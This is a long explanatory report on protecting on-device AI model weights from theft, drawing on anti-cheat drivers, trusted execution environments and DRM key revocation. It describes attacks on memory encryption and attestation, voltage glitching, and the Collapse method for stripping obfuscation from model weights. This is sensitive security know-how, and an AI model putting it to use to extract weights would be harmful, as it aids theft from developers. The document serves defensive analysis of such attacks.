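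In December 2025 Riot disclosed a flaw in this defence. Some motherboards reported to Windows that the IOMMU had been protecting memory since the computer was switched on, but the firmware had failed to set it up properly during the first seconds. A Riot researcher who writes as ItsGamerDoc explained that a card could use those seconds to insert code and hide it before Vanguard loaded. ItsGamerDoc believed that the flaw, if left unnoticed, would have "completely nullified" the industry's existing defences against DMA cheats.

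The flaw affected boards from ASUS, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock. A notice by Sarvepalli (2025) for CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, shows that ASUS and ASRock had heard about it by 14 August, four months before the public did. After the manufacturers issued new firmware, Vanguard began barring some players from *Valorant* until they installed it. The restriction applied to players whose computers were set up too much like those of known cheaters, though Riot didn't necessarily suspect these players of cheating.

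In May 2026 Riot tightened its use of the IOMMU, and cheat hardware costing up to $6,000 stopped working with its games. Some owners claimed that Vanguard had permanently disabled their equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Valorant anti-cheat update soft-bricks $6,000 cheating hardware* called the claims somewhat misleading, because reinstalling Windows fixed the problem. Windows Central quotes Riot saying that Vanguard doesn't damage hardware and that the devices work again once the owner turns off the IOMMU.

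The last kind of cheat works from the picture on the screen instead of the game's memory. Image-recognition software finds an opponent and moves the mouse or fires. It can run on separate equipment that takes its input from a camera or a copy of the video signal, in which case an anti-cheat detects only a mouse. The remaining defense is to look for play that is too fast or too accurate to be human, which a server can do. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) notes that servers can detect only statistical oddities like these, so a cheat that imitates a good but believable player may get through. Still, such a cheat uses only what is on the screen, so it can't show a player opponents hidden behind walls.

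### How well it works

Collins and colleagues (2024) made the most careful attempt to measure whether stronger defences make a difference. They ran 14 small experiments on each of the 11 games, both in the menu and during play. These included altering a game file, attaching a debugger and loading a flawed driver. They recorded whether the game blocked the attempt, crashed or banned the account, and used the results to rank the anti-cheats. They also collected prices from 21 websites that sell cheats, and for 37 days followed the status pages where nine sites tell customers whether each cheat is working.

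| Game, from strongest defence to weakest | Where the anti-cheat runs | Cheats followed | Average time working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Valorant* | Kernel, from startup | 17 | 50% |
| *Fortnite* | Kernel | 29 | 69.8% |
| *Battlefield 2042* | Kernel | 9 | 87.7% |
| *Rainbow Six Siege* | Kernel | 16 | 83.3% |
| *The Finals* | Kernel | 17 | 83.4% |
| *Overwatch 2* | Ordinary program | 10 | 73.8% |
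| *Apex Legends* | Kernel | 25 | 77.2% |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | Kernel | 15 | 72.4% |
| *Counter-Strike 2* (tied) | Ordinary program | 11 | 86.2% |
| *Team Fortress 2* (tied) | Ordinary program | 1 | 100% |
| *Battlefield 1* | Ordinary program | 3 | 98% |

Games with stronger defences tended to have cheats that were more expensive on average (correlation 0.948) and worked less of the time (correlation −0.765), where 1 or −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A game's number of players had almost no correlation with price, which makes it less likely that sellers simply charge more for popular games.

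The result for price is convincing, but the one for working time is less certain. With only 11 games, a standard calculation puts the true correlation for working time anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.9. That correlation also comes mostly from the games at the top and bottom of the table. Among the six games from *Battlefield 2042* to *Warzone*, cheats for the better-defended games tended to work more of the time. The researchers left out defences that run on servers, and they didn't test whether the anti-cheats recognise cheats that are on sale, because they thought it unethical to buy and use them.

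They also estimated that 80 such sites had between 30,000 and 174,000 customers a month, assuming that 0.7% to 4% of visitors buy something. These may be underestimates, because court records showed that one seller sold 5,848 cheats for the game *Destiny 2* in 19 months, and the method would have predicted at most 3,699.

Except for *Rainbow Six Siege*, every game, including *Valorant*, had at least one cheat that worked throughout the period, although the researchers could follow only one cheat for *Team Fortress 2*. A determined customer could always have bought a working cheat for those games, though they might have had to try more than one.

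More recently, in June 2026, Riot's Koskinas said that about 0.7% of ranked PC matches across *Valorant* and *League* had a cheater in them. The figure counts only matches played by people Riot eventually banned, so it leaves out cheaters who were never caught. Even if the true figure is several times higher, most matches are fair.

### What it costs players

An anti-cheat driver has much in common with a rootkit, a type of malware that hides deep in a system. Dorner and Klausner (2024) compared the two in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, using seven criteria, including whether the software evades inspection, starts with the computer, sends data out and is hard to remove. They gave one point for each criterion met and called anything with four or more points rootkit-like. FACEIT Anti-Cheat, which a competitive gaming platform uses, scored five, Vanguard four, BattlEye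 three and Easy Anti-Cheat two. Flame, malware found in the Middle East in 2012, also scored five.

The scores are based on published, sometimes incomplete analyses by security researchers and cheat developers, and they don't measure intent. One of the seven points is for disguising code, which all four anti-cheats and Denuvo do. The paper's details are more informative than its totals. Easy Anti-Cheat continuously sends its servers a list of the drivers on a player's computer, whether or not the player is under suspicion. FACEIT told players to turn off memory integrity, a Windows feature that protects the kernel, so that it could monitor more.

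A fault in an ordinary program crashes that program, but a fault in a driver can crash the whole computer. Some *League* players couldn't start their computers after Riot added Vanguard to the game. Riot said these were rare cases in which players had changed firmware settings that didn't suit the way Windows was installed, PC Gamer reports. In September 2026, a Windows preview update reportedly made *Battlefield 6* and other games with anti-cheat crash (TweakTown, *Windows preview update KB51224010 is reportedly crashing Battlefield 6*, 2026). Players on other operating systems may be shut out entirely. Homola (2026), in *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil*, blames kernel anti-cheat for keeping *Battlefield*, *Valorant* and *Call of Duty* off Valve's Linux-based Steam Machine. Epic Games plans a stronger Linux version of Easy Anti-Cheat, but Garrett (2026),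 in *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable*, doubts that it will withstand attempts to bypass it.

Microsoft wants less outside code in its kernel, especially since July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In *WESP*, DbgMan (2026) reverse-engineered a new Microsoft driver that monitors programs, files and memory access for security products and blocks whatever their rules specify. Products that use it should need less kernel code of their own. Gameland reports that Riot has said it would welcome being able to rely on Windows to protect the Windows kernel.

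Riot took a step in that direction in June 2026, when it began to let some players run Vanguard only while they play. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard finally drops its controversial always-on requirement for anti-cheat* (2026) explains that this depends on a new Windows record of every driver loaded since the computer started. The record is a single number in the TPM, a security chip. Each time a driver loads, the chip replaces the old number with

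new value = H(old value, driver's fingerprint)

where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short number that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. Later software can add to the record but can't remove an entry, so Vanguard can check at launch whether a known bad driver loaded while it was away. It can't learn from this whether somebody exploited an unknown flaw in a driver that it considers safe.

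The new mode also requires Secure Boot, VBS, an active IOMMU and memory integrity, the feature that FACEIT wanted turned off. About 35% of Riot's players met these conditions at launch. The rest would have to change their settings, and their games might run somewhat slower.

### Why a ban can replace a barrier

Anti-cheat can succeed even though people keep getting past it, because a cheater has to evade it for as long as they want to cheat. Cheating is useful only during a match, and each match takes place on the company's servers. If the company detects the cheat a week later, it can close the account and block the computer, and the cheat stops being useful. A new account may not be enough to get back in, since the company has the computer's serial numbers, and *Overwatch 2* also asks for a new phone number.

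Companies can even delay bans. FACEIT usually bans a cheater within a week instead of immediately, so that cheat developers can't tell which action gave the cheat away. The delay lets the cheater spoil a few more matches, but it makes the cheat harder to fix.

Suppose an anti-cheat catches 5% of active cheaters each day. The average cheater then lasts 20 days, and about 95% are gone after two months, which most players would consider a success. If an equally good detector protects a model's weights and a thief needs one day to copy them, the thief has a 95% chance of finishing before anyone notices. If the developer finds out on the second day, it can disable the thief's device or account, but the copied weights will work without either.

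A thief needs to succeed only once, on one computer, so it doesn't matter if the method is expensive, hard to install or blocked by the next update. A company that wants a valuable model can easily afford a $6,000 card, even though that price makes no sense for winning at *Valorant*. The thief can use a motherboard with faulty firmware and never update it, unless the developer refuses to release the key to such a machine. If the model works offline, the thief can also disconnect the computer so that the developer receives no reports.

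Most AI developers couldn't install a driver on customers' phones, because Android and iOS don't let ordinary apps do so. Apple and Google could build similar protection into their systems, and a developer supplying a model to twenty companies could require such protection in the contract. Detection would be more useful with those companies than with anonymous phone owners, because the companies may want the next model, which the developer could withhold.

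## Secure hardware and partly shielded language models

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to keep weights even from an owner who controls the kernel, which an anti-cheat driver can't do. The processor restricts which software can read the TEE's memory. Schneier expected attackers to get past such hardware eventually, and they have tested much of it since 1999.

### How a TEE keeps a secret

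Most Android phones use TrustZone, a TEE technology from the chip designer Arm. It gives the processor two states, secure and non-secure. Android and ordinary apps run in the non-secure state, where the processor can't read the memory reserved for the secure state. The secure state has its own small operating system and a few trusted programs. A memory controller also stops devices such as the graphics processor from reading secure memory directly.

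Memory loses its contents when the phone is off, so the TEE also needs a permanent secret. The factory writes a key into each chip by burning tiny fuses. The chip's circuits can use this key, but ordinary software can't read it.

The TEE also has to run the right software. The processor starts with the boot ROM, a program built permanently into the chip. The boot ROM checks the signature on the next piece of startup code, which checks the one after it. In measured boot, the chip also records a fingerprint of each piece, much as the TPM records drivers for Vanguard, and can sign the result.

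*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can use a phone's trusted execution environment (TEE) to deliver a model. The phone downloads the encrypted weights. Once the TEE passes attestation, it and the developer's server agree on a decryption key that Android can't access. The phone or chip maker normally has to cooperate, because app developers can't install their own programs in the TEE.

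### A mistake in the trusted code

Widevine's highest security level, L1, relies on such a TEE. Zhao, in *Wideshears* (2021), broke L1 on a Pixel 4 XL using only software. Widevine's trusted program failed to check one of the numbers in a command it received from Android. Zhao used this mistake to read and change the program's memory, then made it output the phone's L1 keybox, the 128-byte record that holds the phone's Widevine device key.

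Attackers had little information about Qualcomm's TEE. A failed command often returned only an error code, and Zhao knew of few successful public attacks since 2016. But the isolation didn't help once an attacker could make the trusted program do what they wanted. A TEE that runs a language model needs an inference program inside it, which gives programmers more chances to make a similar mistake.

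### Tapping a server's memory

Server TEEs from Intel and AMD protect much larger programs and encrypt memory so that even the server's administrator can't read it. In October 2025 researchers disclosed three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of the interposer | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
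| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects and replays encrypted data |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Records encrypted data |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data |

KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack's interposer behaves normally while the server checks its memory at startup, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. The attacker can save an encrypted block and put it back later, and the processor accepts the old data as current. According to TechRadar's *Battering down the doors*, the chipmakers had left out the checks that would catch this because omitting them let encryption cover more memory.

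WireTap and TEE.fail observe encrypted data in memory without changing it. They work because the memory encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled block every time. If the data can take only a few values, the attacker can learn the encrypted form of each one and build what Intel (2025) calls a dictionary. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists the 2024 attack HyperTheft, which extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory.

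*TEE.fail* (2025) extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation statements. With such a key, a thief can make an ordinary computer pass as a genuine TEE and receive the model's decryption key.

Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes about three minutes and requires control of the operating system's kernel. A server's owner already has that control. SecurityWeek reports that the attack involves soldering and that the researchers published the interposer's design.

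Intel and AMD didn't dispute that the attacks work. Both consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their TEEs, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix.

TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so anyone who tapped a phone's memory could read the weights directly. But that memory is soldered in place, often on top of the processor, which makes its connections much harder to reach than those of memory in a socket.

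### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One games console, released in 2013, is the best evidence that hardware can resist tampering by its owner for a long time. Almost six years after its release, Tony Chen of Microsoft said in a talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but not the Xbox One or Sony's PlayStation 4. Chen explained that Microsoft assumed the owner could tamper with the flash storage, the hard drive and even the memory, so it designed the console to trust only the processor chip.

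Microsoft could also replace almost everything an attacker might break. Each layer of software had its own protection, and the keys changed between versions, so breaking one version didn't let an attacker decrypt later updates or games, according to Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026).

The exception was the boot ROM, which Microsoft couldn't change after manufacture. It contained only about 19 KB of program code, and Microsoft had added random delays to make physical attacks hard to time. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack that defeated it. Bliss briefly drops the chip's supply voltage twice during startup, each time making the processor skip or garble an instruction. The first drop disables memory protection, and the second makes the processor run the attacker's code.

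Each voltage drop in the Xbox One attack succeeds about 1% of the time, so both succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right timing took millions more attempts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, called the attack "an impressive feat". TechSpot reports that it gives the attacker control of every layer of software and access to private keys.

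The attack works only on early Xbox One hardware. Weston had already said in *Hardening With Hardware* (2018) that the later Xbox One X was protected against such glitches. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes Bliss as impractical for widespread use. That is fair for people who want to play games, but not for a model thief, who could make 10,000 attempts in less than six hours if each took two seconds.

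Attackers' lack of interest also partly explains the twelve years. Commenters on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, point out that Microsoft let owners install their own software in a developer mode, and that people who wanted to pirate games or cheat could do so on a PC. Forum comments are weak evidence, but Denuvo's record shows how much a shortage of attackers can matter.

Other devices have done less well. In June 2026 researchers released an attack on the boot ROM of iPhones from the XS to the 11, first sold in 2018 and 2019. *Unpatchable BootROM Exploit 'usbliter8' Released for iPhone XS Through iPhone 11* (iClarified, 2026) says that Apple can't fix these phones with an update, though they are too old to run its larger on-device model. In October somebody reportedly jailbroke the Nintendo Switch 2, then only 16 months old, with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex (Mirchandani, *Nintendo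 Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, 2026). If AI takes over more of the tedious work in such attacks, future hardware may not last as long as the Xbox One did, even if it is just as well designed.

### Fitting a language model into a phone

Phone TEEs were designed for small jobs such as checking fingerprints and handling keys. TrustZone can protect only eight regions of memory. Each must be contiguous, and phones usually reserve them at startup. Llama 3 8B takes up 8 GB at 8 bits per weight, and even the best-equipped phones have at most 24 GB, so permanently reserving 8 GB for the model would leave other apps short of memory.

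The phone could instead reserve the memory each time somebody uses the model. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting delay on a small computer with a phone-type chip. Starting the inference program, clearing enough memory, and reading and decrypting the weights took a total of 11.6 seconds before the model began to process the prompt.

Speed is also a problem. Phones normally run models on a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip component built for multiplying matrices, but the NPU usually belongs to the non-secure side. Without it, the model took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. The NPU's full driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and putting all of it inside the TEE would add many places where the kind of mistake Zhao found could occur.

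A language model always uses its layers in the same order, so TZ-LLM can load and decrypt later layers while the processor works on earlier ones, adding secure memory as it goes. When the model is idle, TZ-LLM keeps the first few layers in secure memory if there is room, so that the next answer can start sooner. For the NPU, it leaves scheduling and power management to the ordinary driver and puts only about 1,000 lines of code in the TEE, which take control of the NPU for each secure job and then give it back.

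TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected system that used the same loading method, depending on the model and task. It then generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly, which most users would hardly notice.

This prototype runs on a development board and protects only against software attacks. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. They also have to trust the TEE's operating system and the inference program inside it. Still, the results suggest that a phone maker willing to change its software could run a useful model entirely inside the TEE.

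### Disguising the weights

Most researchers have assumed that the fast processor will stay outside the TEE. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that a cut-down version of Llama 2 on a desktop computer produced 1.81 tokens per second inside a TEE, 17.40 on an unprotected graphics processor, and 8.44 with the work split between the two.

In partial shielding, the TEE does the small calculations and leaves the large matrix multiplications to the graphics processor (GPU). The TEE disguises each weight matrix before sending it to the GPU. The GPU multiplies by the disguised matrix, and the TEE corrects the result.

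Here is a small example, with the input x written as a row so that the layer calculates xW:

x = (2, 1)

| W | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |

The correct answer is xW = (5, 3, 4). To disguise W, the TEE multiplies its columns by the secret numbers 2, 5 and 3, then moves the third column to the front:

| Disguised W | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
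| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Row 2 | 12 | 6 | −5 |

The GPU multiplies x by this matrix and gets (12, 10, 15). The TEE puts these numbers back in their original order, giving (10, 15, 12), and divides them by 2, 5 and 3 to get (5, 3, 4).

The correction takes little compute. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the GPU does about 16.8 million multiplications for each token, and the TEE does 4,096 divisions.

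A completely random disguise would be safer. The TEE could add a matrix R of random numbers to W, and the sum would reveal nothing about W to the GPU. But the TEE would then have to subtract xR from the result, and calculating xR takes as much work as calculating xW. Practical schemes therefore use disguises with a simple structure, which an attacker can look for.

In the example, the column (1, 3) became (2, 6), which is twice as long but points in the same direction. Suppose the developer made W by fine-tuning a public model in which the same column is (1.1, 2.9). The directions are almost identical, so the attacker can tell where the disguised column belongs. Dividing the public column's length, about 3.10, by the disguised column's, about 6.32, also gives a scale of 0.49, close to the correct 0.5. Matching is easier with real columns, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers, because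 unrelated columns then rarely point in nearly the same direction.

### How Collapse removes the disguise

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that seven published schemes use only four kinds of disguise. Besides reordering and scaling columns, a scheme can change a small fraction of the weights (a sparse mask, S) or add noise that varies in only a few directions (a low-rank mask, L). Any efficient combination of the four can be written as

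disguised W = (W + S + L) D Π

where D scales the columns and Π reorders them. None of this hides the directions of the columns very well. Their attack, Collapse, exploits this in three stages.

1. **Match the columns.** Some schemes regularly change their keys, so the attacker can record several disguised versions of the same matrix. If 32 columns from one version match 32 from another, and each mask varies in two directions, the 64 columns contain only 36 independent directions. Each mismatch adds one. The attacker swaps columns until the number stops falling.
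2. **Remove the noise.** With four matched versions, the attacker can work out which directions the added noise uses and subtract it.
3. **Compare with the public model.** The attacker uses the public model to find the columns' original order and approximate lengths, and to replace weights that look altered. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the result on a small amount of data.

Changing keys more often can therefore make the attack easier, because each change gives the attacker another version to compare.

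Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on four models with 86 million to 1.54 billion parameters: BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The attacker had at most 1% as much data as the developer used for fine-tuning. For MNLI, a set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, that is fewer than 4,000 examples. The table gives average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

| What the attacker starts with | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
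| --- | --- |
| The protected model's real weights | 91.1% |
| Weights recovered from LoRO | 90.6% |
| Weights recovered from TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
| Weights recovered from NNSplitter | 90.5% |
| Weights recovered from TSQP | 90.5% |
| Weights recovered from ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| Weights recovered from all four disguises combined | 90.0% |
| The public model only | 62.5% |
| Disguised weights, used as they are | About 40% |

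The disguises stopped an attacker who only copied the disguised weights, but Collapse removed almost all of the protection. The recovered models are surrogates that perform about as well as the originals, though their weights aren't identical. All the tasks were sorting text or pictures into categories, so the results don't show how well a stolen chatbot would write.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a replacement that mixes the columns together, and the rows too, so that no original column appears by itself. Against this replacement, Collapse reached an average accuracy of only 62.2%, no better than starting from the public model. In one case, though, the surrogate was 31% more accurate than one made from the public model alone, and in two others it was 22% less accurate.

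The researchers tested the new scheme against the Collapse attack without adapting the attack to it, and they don't claim universal security. Their prototype was slow. One block of BERT-Base took about 0.9 seconds, of which the GPU's calculations took only 5 milliseconds. Older schemes took about as long on the same setup, and most of the time went on moving data and correcting results.

### Models trained from scratch

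Collapse assumes that the protected model is a fine-tuned version of one the attacker can download. That is reasonable for many apps, and probably for the next Gemini Nano, which is based on the open Gemma 4. In such cases the attacker already has most of the model, and the disguise protects only what the developer added.

If a developer trains a model from scratch and never publishes a closely related model, the first two stages of the attack still work, because they only compare disguised versions with one another. They would give the attacker columns that point in nearly the right directions but have the wrong lengths and an unknown order. A few thousand examples might not be enough to correct the lengths and recover the order.

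But the attacker may not need a public model to find the order. In the older schemes, the GPU often handles both the disguised output of one layer and the undisguised input to the next. An attacker who runs many prompts might notice which outputs rise and fall with which inputs. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't settle whether training from scratch would protect a model.

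*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) describes an attack that doesn't use a public model. It targets a design based on TransLinkGuard, which reorders weights and has the TEE reorder the data to match. The GPU has access to the data before and after this reordering, so comparing the two versions would reveal the secret order. To prevent this, the TEE adds random noise to the data and later subtracts the noise's effect from the result.

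As with the random matrix R, calculating the effect of fresh noise takes as much work as the original multiplication. The TEE therefore prepares a small set of noise patterns and their effects in advance, and mixes them in new proportions each time. But the mixtures all vary in the same few directions. An attacker who watches enough of them can find those directions, filter them out and recover the secret order.

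The attack took about six minutes to recover the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. It also works at the scale of models with 405 billion parameters. The attack breaks only the shortcut that makes the scheme fast enough to use, not the trusted execution environment (TEE) itself.

### Amulet's stronger claim

Mao and colleagues' system, Amulet, multiplies weight matrices by secret random matrices on both sides. It also disguises the steps between the multiplications, so the GPU can run the whole model without returning to the TEE after each layer. The TEE disguises the input at the start and recovers the answer at the end.

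Mao and colleagues say they have proved that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights. Their proof is information-theoretic, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power. If it is right, an attack like Collapse would have no information to exploit. The proof doesn't cover distillation, and it assumes that attackers can't extract the secrets held in the TEE.

Amulet takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model. A phone that normally generates 20 tokens per second would generate about four to seven with Amulet. Mao and colleagues tested it on models from ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Zhou and colleagues didn't include it in their tests of Collapse. Several earlier schemes also looked secure until somebody designed an attack for them, so other researchers should check the proof before a developer relies on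 it.

TZ-LLM appears to slow a model down far less than Amulet does, although the two teams used different hardware. TZ-LLM needs an NPU that the TEE can take over, whereas Amulet works with a GPU that the TEE doesn't control. If phone makers let the TEE use the NPU, developers will have little reason to disguise weights.

### Confidential GPUs on a partner's premises

Some server GPUs can run inside a protected environment. Nvidia's H100, the first with this feature, has been available since 2023, and Google began offering it in confidential cloud servers in 2025. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected virtual machine or the GPU, and the developer can request attestation from both before releasing the key. The GPU computes with ordinary weights, so the developer doesn't need to disguise them mathematically.

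This would suit a developer that lets a partner run a large model on the partner's own servers. The partner's administrators could start and stop the model but not read its weights. But Nvidia's protection relies on a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor, which TEE.fail attacks. TEE.fail shows that an attacker with keys from that processor can run GPU work outside the protected environment and still pass Nvidia's attestation.

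A cloud company can keep its customers away from the hardware, but a partner with the server in its own building can open the case. The developer therefore also needs locked cabinets, cameras, inspections and a contract that allows them. It could inspect and seal particular machines, register their attestation keys, and release the weights only to those machines, so that a key extracted from another server would be useless. This is feasible for twenty partners but not for a hundred million phones.

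## Revoking keys, and why a leaked model cannot be recalled

Designers of copy protection usually expect some keys to leak, so they plan how to recover. Revocation means declaring a leaked key invalid so that it unlocks nothing issued afterwards. A system that can restore its protection for future releases this way is called renewable. The DVD was meant to be renewable, but its cipher was too weak for the plan to work. The film industry tried again with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray discs and protected HD DVD, a rival format that failed in 2008.

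### How a disc can shut out one player

A disc player may never connect to the internet, so news of a revocation has to arrive on the discs themselves. The specification from the system's licensing body, AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012), describes how this works:

1. The manufacturer stores a set of secret device keys in each player.
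2. Each disc carries a media key block, which contains several encrypted copies of a single key, the media key. Each copy is meant for a different group of players.
3. The player finds a group that it belongs to, calculates that group's processing key from its device keys, and decrypts the media key.
4. The media key unlocks the title keys, which decrypt the film.

A revoked player belongs to none of the groups on new discs, so it can't get the media key. Revocation works even if the owner has altered the player to ignore it, because the player still lacks the right key.

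The hard part is choosing the groups. Separate copies of the media key for a billion players would take up 16 GB, nearly two-thirds of a single-layer Blu-ray disc. AACS instead uses a method that Naor, Naor and Lotspiech presented in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* in 2001. It arranges the players at the bottom of a branching tree. Each group contains all the players below one branch except those below a smaller branch within it, so the method is called subset difference.

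In a tree of eight players, the top splits into players 1–4 and 5–8, each half splits into two pairs, and each pair splits into single players. If player 3's keys leak, each new disc needs only one copy of the media key, encrypted for the group "everyone except 3".

The other seven players must be able to calculate that group's key and player 3 must not, although nobody at the factory knew which player would leak. The scheme solves this with a function that is easy to run forwards and practically impossible to run backwards. From the device key for one branch, the function produces device keys for the two branches below it, and a processing key for the group "everyone except the players below this branch". Each player gets device keys only for the branches that lead away from its own path down the tree.

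| Player | Device key it starts from | How it gets the device key for 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Branch 3–4 | One step down |
| 4 | Branch 3 | Already has it |
| 5 to 8 | Branch 1–4 | Two steps down |
| 3 | None that leads to 3 | Can't |

Player 3 holds device keys for branches 1–2, 4 and 5–8. It can use these to derive keys further down those branches, but not the key for its own position.

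To revoke both 3 and 6, the disc needs two groups, "players 1–4 except 3" and "players 5–8 except 6". These groups use separate keys for the smaller trees, so each player needs three device keys for the whole tree, two for its half and one for its pair. A seventh key covers discs with no revocations. Without the one-way function, a player would need to store 17 keys, one for each group it could belong to.

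In general, with N players of which r are revoked, each player stores

½(log₂N)² + ½ log₂N + 1

keys, and the media key block needs at most 2r − 1 entries. In simulations by Naor and colleagues, the average was about 1.25r. AACS numbers its players with 31 bits, enough for about 2 billion. At that size a player would store 497 keys, or about 8 KB, instead of more than 8 billion keys. Revoking 1,000 players at random would add only about 20 KB of encrypted keys to each disc.

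An AI developer could use the same method to publish one encrypted model file for a hundred million phones while excluding a few thousand of them. The cryptography is efficient and nobody is known to have broken it, but AACS had other problems.

### Revocation in practice, 2007

In December 2006 people began to extract title keys, each of which opened a single film, from programs that play discs on a PC. On 11 February 2007 someone called Arnezami extracted a processing key from one of these programs. *AACS* (2007), a blog series from Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, explains that this one key opened every disc on the market because they all listed the same 512 processing keys, although AACS LA could have used different ones on different discs. Later that month, someone published device keys from the player program WinDVD.

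AACS LA could have revoked these keys immediately, but every copy of WinDVD, including those of honest customers, would then have stopped playing new discs. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) describes how the manufacturers issued new versions first. Corel, which owned WinDVD, released its update on 6 April, and AACS LA announced that month that it was expiring the old keys. The journalist Jon Healey, quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), called revoking software "a blunt instrument" because it affected everyone who used the program.

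The news report *HD DVD Blu-ray protection in question after attacks* predicted that discs issued after 23 April would reject the old version of WinDVD. But according to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), the first discs that revoked the leaked player keys were due on sale on 22 May, about three months after the leak. One reason for the delay was that AACS LA's contracts gave manufacturers 90 days' notice before a revocation.

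People who got the new discs early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked. But on 17 May, five days before the discs went on sale, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying software to handle them. It had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked the others. On 23 May someone posted a new processing key in a comment on the Princeton blog, so people no longer needed SlySoft's secret key.

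Princeton CITP pointed out that attackers could stockpile keys and release them one at a time. If each revocation takes three months, four spare keys last a year, during which the attacker can find more. The EFF, which campaigns against DRM, said in slides for a 2007 Chaos Computer Club event that SlySoft was breaking media key blocks faster than AACS LA could update them. Later results varied more. A version introduced in April 2008 lasted five days and another that August was broken on the day it appeared, but the keys for a September version took about six months to become public.

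Even a perfectly timed revocation would have protected only new discs. An earlier post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series had explained that revoked keys still decrypt older titles, because the data on discs already sold doesn't change. AACS LA demanded that websites remove the February processing key. When the news site Digg complied, its users posted the key so many times that Digg stopped removing it. Anyone who has that key can still use it to decrypt a disc from before the revocation.

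### HDCP and the loss of the master key

AACS could still protect future discs because the leaked keys didn't reveal other players' keys. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen, didn't have this advantage.

In HDCP's original design, each device has 40 public bits, half of which are ones, and 40 secret numbers. When two devices connect, they exchange their public bits. Each device then adds up its own secret numbers at the positions where the other device's public bits are ones. A central authority has chosen the secret numbers so that both devices get the same total, which becomes their shared key.

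A toy version with two numbers instead of 40 shows the weakness:

| Device | Public bits | Secret numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 0 | 3, 5 |
| B | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

B's bits select A's second number, which is 5. A's bits select B's first number, also 5, so the two agree. Suppose an attacker extracts both lists of secret numbers and invents device C with public bits 1, 1. Adding the lists gives C the secret numbers 8 and 7. When C connects to A, C selects its 8, and A adds 3 and 5 to get 8. C also works with B, since both get 7. The attacker can now make a key for any device because the two lists together contain the authority's whole secret.

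In 2001, nine years before the master key became public, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that the real system fails in the same way. An attacker who has the keys of 40 suitable devices can calculate the master secret in seconds. A random set of 40 is suitable about 30% of the time, and a random set of 50 almost always contains 40 that are. The attacker might not have to break into any devices, since a manufacturer could buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000.

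Revocation can't repair this, because a revocation list can include only keys that the authority knows about, and the attacker can keep generating new ones. Crosby and colleagues also described a device that copies the public bits of whatever it connects to and calculates the matching secret numbers, so the other device could block it only by rejecting its own identity.

In September 2010, somebody posted what appeared to be the HDCP master key online, as Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* reported. Intel confirmed a few days later that the key was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. Whoever posted it may have calculated it from device keys, as the 2001 paper predicted, or got it from an insider. The immediate effect on piracy was uncertain. Schneier's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* quotes a news report that said using the key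 required custom hardware, whereas anyone could run the programs that copied DVDs.

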